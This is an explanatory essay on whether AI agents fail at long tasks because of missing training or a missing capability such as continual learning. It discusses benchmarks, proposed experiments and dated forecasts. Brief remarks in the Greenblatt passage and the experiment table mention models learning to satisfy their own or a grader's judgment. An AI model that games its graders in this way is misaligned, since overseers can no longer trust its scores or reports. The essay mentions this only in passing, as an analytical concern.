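The ability to learn in context also came from training. Karpathy says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and also builds the internal circuits that let it pick up patterns from its context window. He recalls research on a toy version, in which a network receives pairs of numbers that lie on a line, such as (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 7), then a 4, and has to answer 9. Researchers found signs that the network's layers were doing something like gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in ordinary training. As Karpathy remembers it, they also set a network's weights by hand so that it carried out gradient descent as it read.

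A network with frozen weights can therefore run a small learning procedure, at least for fitting straight lines. Karpathy adds that nobody knows how in-context learning works in general. But if one kind of training produced some of this ability, another might produce more, and frozen weights alone don't show that an agent can't learn its job.

The distinction between a new objective and more training is also unclear. If a laboratory rewarded a model for ten related claims together, so that useful notes increased its reward, this could count as either a new objective or ordinary training on longer tasks.

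Greenblatt doubts that models differ from people in kind. In a reply to Patel that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he suggests that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models can learn the same way through RL, but they judge their own work less reliably than people do, especially when they are also training to satisfy that judgment, and they learn less from each adjustment. Greenblatt thinks both are differences of degree and are already shrinking.

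A difference of degree can still be enormous. In Patel's 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the optimists concede that models learn about a millionth as much from each training example as people do. Closing that gap would take about 20 doublings in the amount learned per example. Greenblatt expects developers to work around the gap instead, by using far more data and computing power than any person could. He thinks AI research could become fully automated before models learn as efficiently as the best people. Agents would then still lack that efficiency, but they would need it less.

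### Five tests and what confuses them

The table lists five experiments, the result each explanation predicts and the most likely ways to misread it.

| Experiment | Training-gap prediction | Missing-capability prediction | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train in one domain, test in another | Gains reach unfamiliar applications and new kinds of work, and grow as practice becomes more varied | Gains stay close to what the agent practised | Both domains may use the same harness or style of grading, and the agent may have learned only that |
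| Change only the harness | Large effects now, which shrink as laboratories train models to manage their own records | Agents remember more facts but still don't improve with experience | The new harness may add tools or a stronger model's advice, or the model may have trained with it |
| Lengthen a task but keep each step easy | The failure rate per step may rise with length now, but training on long tasks flattens it | The rate still rises after that training | Later steps often require more memory, so they aren't equally easy |
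| Run related tasks with and without history | History helps a little now and more after training on sequences of tasks | History keeps helping only a little | The agent may gain from saved files or from learning what the grader likes |
| Improve short-answer reasoning and hold agent training fixed | Little gain on agent tasks | Little gain on agent tasks | Puzzles that a model solves with tools are already agent practice |

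In the last row, the prediction is the same whether models lack agent practice or a capability, because practice in mathematics isn't expected to make up for either. The experiment tests whether better reasoning alone will turn models into good agents, and a large gain would count against both explanations.

The other four experiments can distinguish the explanations only if researchers also vary the training. Both sides accept that current agents do badly on long tasks and benefit modestly from their history. They disagree about what would happen after much more training, and one finished model's score can't show that.

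To run the experiment with history, a laboratory could train two copies of a model on the same office tasks. One copy would do the tasks singly, and the other would do them in sequences, with its earlier work in view and a reward for the whole sequence. The laboratory would then test both in an unfamiliar office, with and without their history. Suppose both copies score 0.40 without history, but with it the first scores 0.52 and the second 0.64. By Asawa and colleagues' measure, their gains are 20% and 40%, so sequence training has doubled what the model gains from experience. If both copies gained 20%, sequence training would have made no difference, and an architectural limit would look more likely.

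If an agent stops improving with more training, that does not prove the capability is absent. Microsoft's experiment would have shown a plateau if it had varied only the number of attempts and not the number of applications, and a researcher might have mistaken that plateau for a limit. A flat curve can also mean that the practice was too short or badly graded. Repeated failures therefore can't prove that a skill is impossible, although a single successful training run would show that it was merely untrained. A claim about architecture needs a mathematical argument like Merrill and Sabharwal's, and theirs covers only what a transformer can do in one pass.

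### Computer use as a worked case

Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified and 20.6% of the long ones in *OSWorld 2.0*. The table helps determine how much of that difference comes from too little practice.

Transfer has been tested best. Given the gains on unfamiliar websites, clicking, navigating and filling in forms were probably untrained skills in 2025. Scores on short tasks have since risen, as the training-gap explanation predicts. The transfer experiments used small models and short tasks, so they can't explain the failures on long tasks.

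Several of those failures look like habits. XLANG Lab found that agents guessed when they could have asked the simulated user, skipped the final check, and spent under 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors. An agent that can send an email can also ask a question. A simple experiment would add the same instruction to every task, such as "reread the inbox before submitting, and ask if two records disagree". If completion rose sharply, the agents could already do these things but had not learned when to do them. The instruction must be the same for every task, because one written for a particular task would reveal where the trap is.

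Experiments on the harness are harder to interpret. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) presents software for long tasks and tests it on OSWorld 2.0. The official baselines mostly operate the desktop by clicking and typing, but the new harness also lets the agent run shell commands to inspect files, execute scripts and process long texts. A better score could therefore come from better task management or from better tools. The team also used the same model, Alibaba's qwen3.7-plus, as the agent, the simulated user and the judge of open-ended results. Such judgments account for 11.5% of an OSWorld 2.0 score on average, so a lenient judge couldn't change partial credit much. It could affect strict completion more, because one disputed checkpoint can decide whether a task counts as complete.

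To isolate the effect of length, researchers would need tasks that are otherwise the same. OSWorld 2.0 can't provide them. XLANG Lab chose tasks that are hard because their steps depend on one another and rejected tasks that were long only through repetition, so its three-hour tasks are more intricate than its 45-minute ones as well as longer. Repetitive tasks would suit this experiment better. For example, an agent could file claims with 5, 20 and 80 receipts under identical rules. If it handled 99% of receipts correctly at every length, it would get 95%, 82% and 45% of the claims entirely right. A score far below 45% on the longest claims would suggest that it was losing track. Researchers could then train it on claims with 80 receipts and see whether the score improved.

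OSWorld 2.0 also can't show whether agents learn on the job. Each task starts from its own prepared workspace, and nothing carries over to the next. An agent could complete all 108 tasks and still file its hundredth claim the same way it filed its first. High scores would settle the argument about long computer tasks but would not answer Patel's argument about employees.

XLANG Lab did vary how hard the models think before acting, and even with the most reasoning, their scores stayed far below those on short tasks. Longer thinking at test time isn't the same as more training in reasoning, so this is only loosely related to the last row of the table. Outsiders also can't learn much from comparing successive models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. It says Astra's abilities came from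 combined work on pretraining, RL and alignment. The improvement fits the training-gap explanation, but OpenAI hasn't published how much agent practice contributed to it.

### Dated forecasts

Laboratories are unlikely to publish such controlled comparisons of their best models, so another test is checking whether forecasts with dates come true. This is a better test of how soon agents will catch up than of why they lag, because an agent could reach a milestone on time through either more practice or a new method.

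| Forecaster | Claim | Made | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Bricken | Reliable computer-use agents that can do someone's taxes on request | 2025 | End of 2026 | Not shown |
| Bricken | Automation of white-collar tasks, even if AI progress stalls | 2025 | Within five years | Open |
| Patel | Even odds that AI does a small business's taxes end to end | June 2025 | 2028 | Open |
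| Patel | Even odds that AI learns any white-collar job as a person does | June 2025 | 2032 | Open |
| Karpathy | Agents that work like an employee or intern | October 2025 | About 2035 | Open |
| Douglas | A satisfying solution to continual learning | By January 2026 | End of 2026 | No sign of it |
| Patel | Models that improve mainly through deployment | 2026 | End of 2027 | Open |

#### Taxes and office work

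An early sign of this optimism was Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, which had "2027 AGI" in its title (AGI is AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Trenton Bricken stated the training-gap forecast more clearly a year later. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, quotes him as saying that data on white-collar tasks is so easy for labs to collect, and the tasks are worth so much, that we should expect them to be automated within five years even if AI progress "totally stalls". This forecast depends entirely on training data and requires no new capability. Patel replied that under a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped. Since progress hasn't stopped, nobody can test either claim directly.

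Douglas told Patel in their 2025 interview that computer use was behind where he had expected, but called this "a sort of temporary lapse". He and Bricken expected reliable agents by the end of 2026. By Patel's account, they meant a user could say "Go do my taxes" and the agent would search emails, online orders and Slack messages, chase missing invoices, decide which expenses were for business, ask about doubtful cases and submit the return.

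OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra shows the model filling in a Form 1040, the American individual tax return. Filling in the form is the last step of the job Douglas and Bricken described, and by far the easiest to practise. The expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 requires the earlier steps on a smaller scale, and the best models complete between 30% and 40% of such tasks. "Reliable" was therefore too optimistic for 2026, unless Anthropic's 89.3% on the newer version of the test turns out to have been scored strictly.

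Patel's own date for taxes holds up better. He set a harder standard, the work a competent general manager could do in a week. METR's trend gives a computer-use horizon of about 45 minutes in September 2026, and a 40-hour week is about 53 times as long. Reaching it would take between five and six doublings, or about 23 months at four months each, which gives a date of August 2028. This calculation favors agents, because it assumes that the trend continues and requires only a 50% success rate. It suggests that Patel, the best-known sceptic, and the optimists who trust the trend are only a year or two apart on computer use.

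#### Learning on the job

Patel's 2032 forecast requires an AI video editor to understand his preferences, channel and audience after six months as deeply as a human editor would. In June 2025 he found it hard to see how this could happen within a few years, because there was no obvious way to build continuous learning into the models of the time. He also predicted that a "broken early version" would appear long before an AI that learns like a person. Cursor's updates to Composer every five hours in 2026 arguably fit that description, though every user gets the same updates.

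His 2026 essay is more optimistic about the near term. He writes that by the end of 2027 an agent's context may last for a full week of work, and most improvement would come from use after release. He presents this as a possible scenario and gives no probability for it. It is consistent with the 2032 forecast, since a model could improve through deployment for years before it learned every office job as well as a person.

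Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expected the same thing sooner. According to Mowshowitz, he gave even odds of flexible learning by the end of 2028 because he thinks AI systems will be speeding up AI research by then. In his scenario, developers were adding a fine-tuning run every week, and later every day, by early 2027, partly using data from real jobs. Cursor was updating more often than that in March 2026, so he may have been right about the clumsy first stage. His main claim, that automated research will produce an elegant version soon afterwards, remains untested.

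Douglas's prediction has the earliest deadline. Transformer quoted him in January 2026 as saying that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" that year, a few months after Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. Neither defined success, and "satisfying" is vague. In August 2026, though, Patel was still describing a future change. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* suggests checking whether users lose anything when they switch agents. If agents learned from each customer, switching would be like dismissing an employee with months of experience and training a new one. Patel could start a software project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code without losing anything, so by that test continual learning had not arrived.

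In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, RL pioneer Richard Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" by methods that he and his colleague Khurram Javed are developing. They also argue that the world is too complicated for any simulator to capture, so an agent has to keep updating itself. This is an optimistic version of the missing-capability view, and Sequoia, the investor that published the interview, has an interest in that optimism.

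#### Karpathy's decade

When Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents were about a decade away, he meant agents that an employer would choose over a human employee or intern. He listed what current agents lacked, including intelligence, computer use and continual learning, and called the problems tractable but difficult. His estimate was an intuition from about 15 years of seeing how predictions turned out. Transformer quotes him as saying that continual learning was only "three or four or five" big papers away.

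One item on his list has changed a lot since then, because the best agents now beat people on short desktop tasks. At the launch of Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Its own figure of 72.6% on long computer tasks, which includes partial credit, falls well short of that standard for office work.

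A smarter model also isn't always more useful. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced better computer use in November 2026. In *AI #197*, however, Mowshowitz judged the new Astra smarter than its predecessor but worse in many practical ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's impression, though it fits Karpathy's view that several separate problems remain. A year is also too short to test a ten-year forecast.

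### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz would bet on both milestones arriving sooner than Patel predicted in 2025. He also rejects the premise that agents have to learn like employees before they can matter much. He argues that models would transform the economy even if they stayed at roughly their 2025 level and never gained continual learning, because companies would reorganise work around what models can do instead of trying to replace each worker.

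He thinks people underestimate how much could be done with existing methods. Many employees become productive only after years of training, and a doctor needs more than a decade. Few companies have put comparable effort into preparing a model for one job. Patel could collect many examples of his edits and load them at the start of every session. A programmer could explain an optimisation in a comment beside the code, where the agent would see it before undoing the work. Unlike a real teacher, the saxophone teacher could start again with the same pupil, in exactly the same state, as often as she liked.

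Mowshowitz says doing taxes breaks down into short steps that a person or another model can check, so laboratories can train each step separately. He thinks most of the work is done if clicking and menu navigation become reliable enough. The OSWorld 2.0 results count against this, because agents had more trouble fitting the steps together than carrying them out. Some steps are also hard to check alone. A reviewer can confirm that a receipt matches its entry, but has to know everything the business bought to confirm that no receipt is missing.

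His economic claim is harder to test, because most companies have barely started. Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, from November 2026, quotes the economist Samuel Hammond as saying that only about half of the Fortune 500 had adopted AI, with very low spending. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he still occasionally met Fortune 100 firms with no coding agents at all, and a European logistics company blamed German works councils for its failure to use AI. In 2025, Patel's explanation was that human-like work is hard to get out of models, not that managers were stodgy. Better agents wouldn't remove the obstacle of works councils, however. Low adoption is consistent with either account. More telling evidence would be companies that have rebuilt their work around agents but still have to keep people in the same jobs because the agents don't learn.
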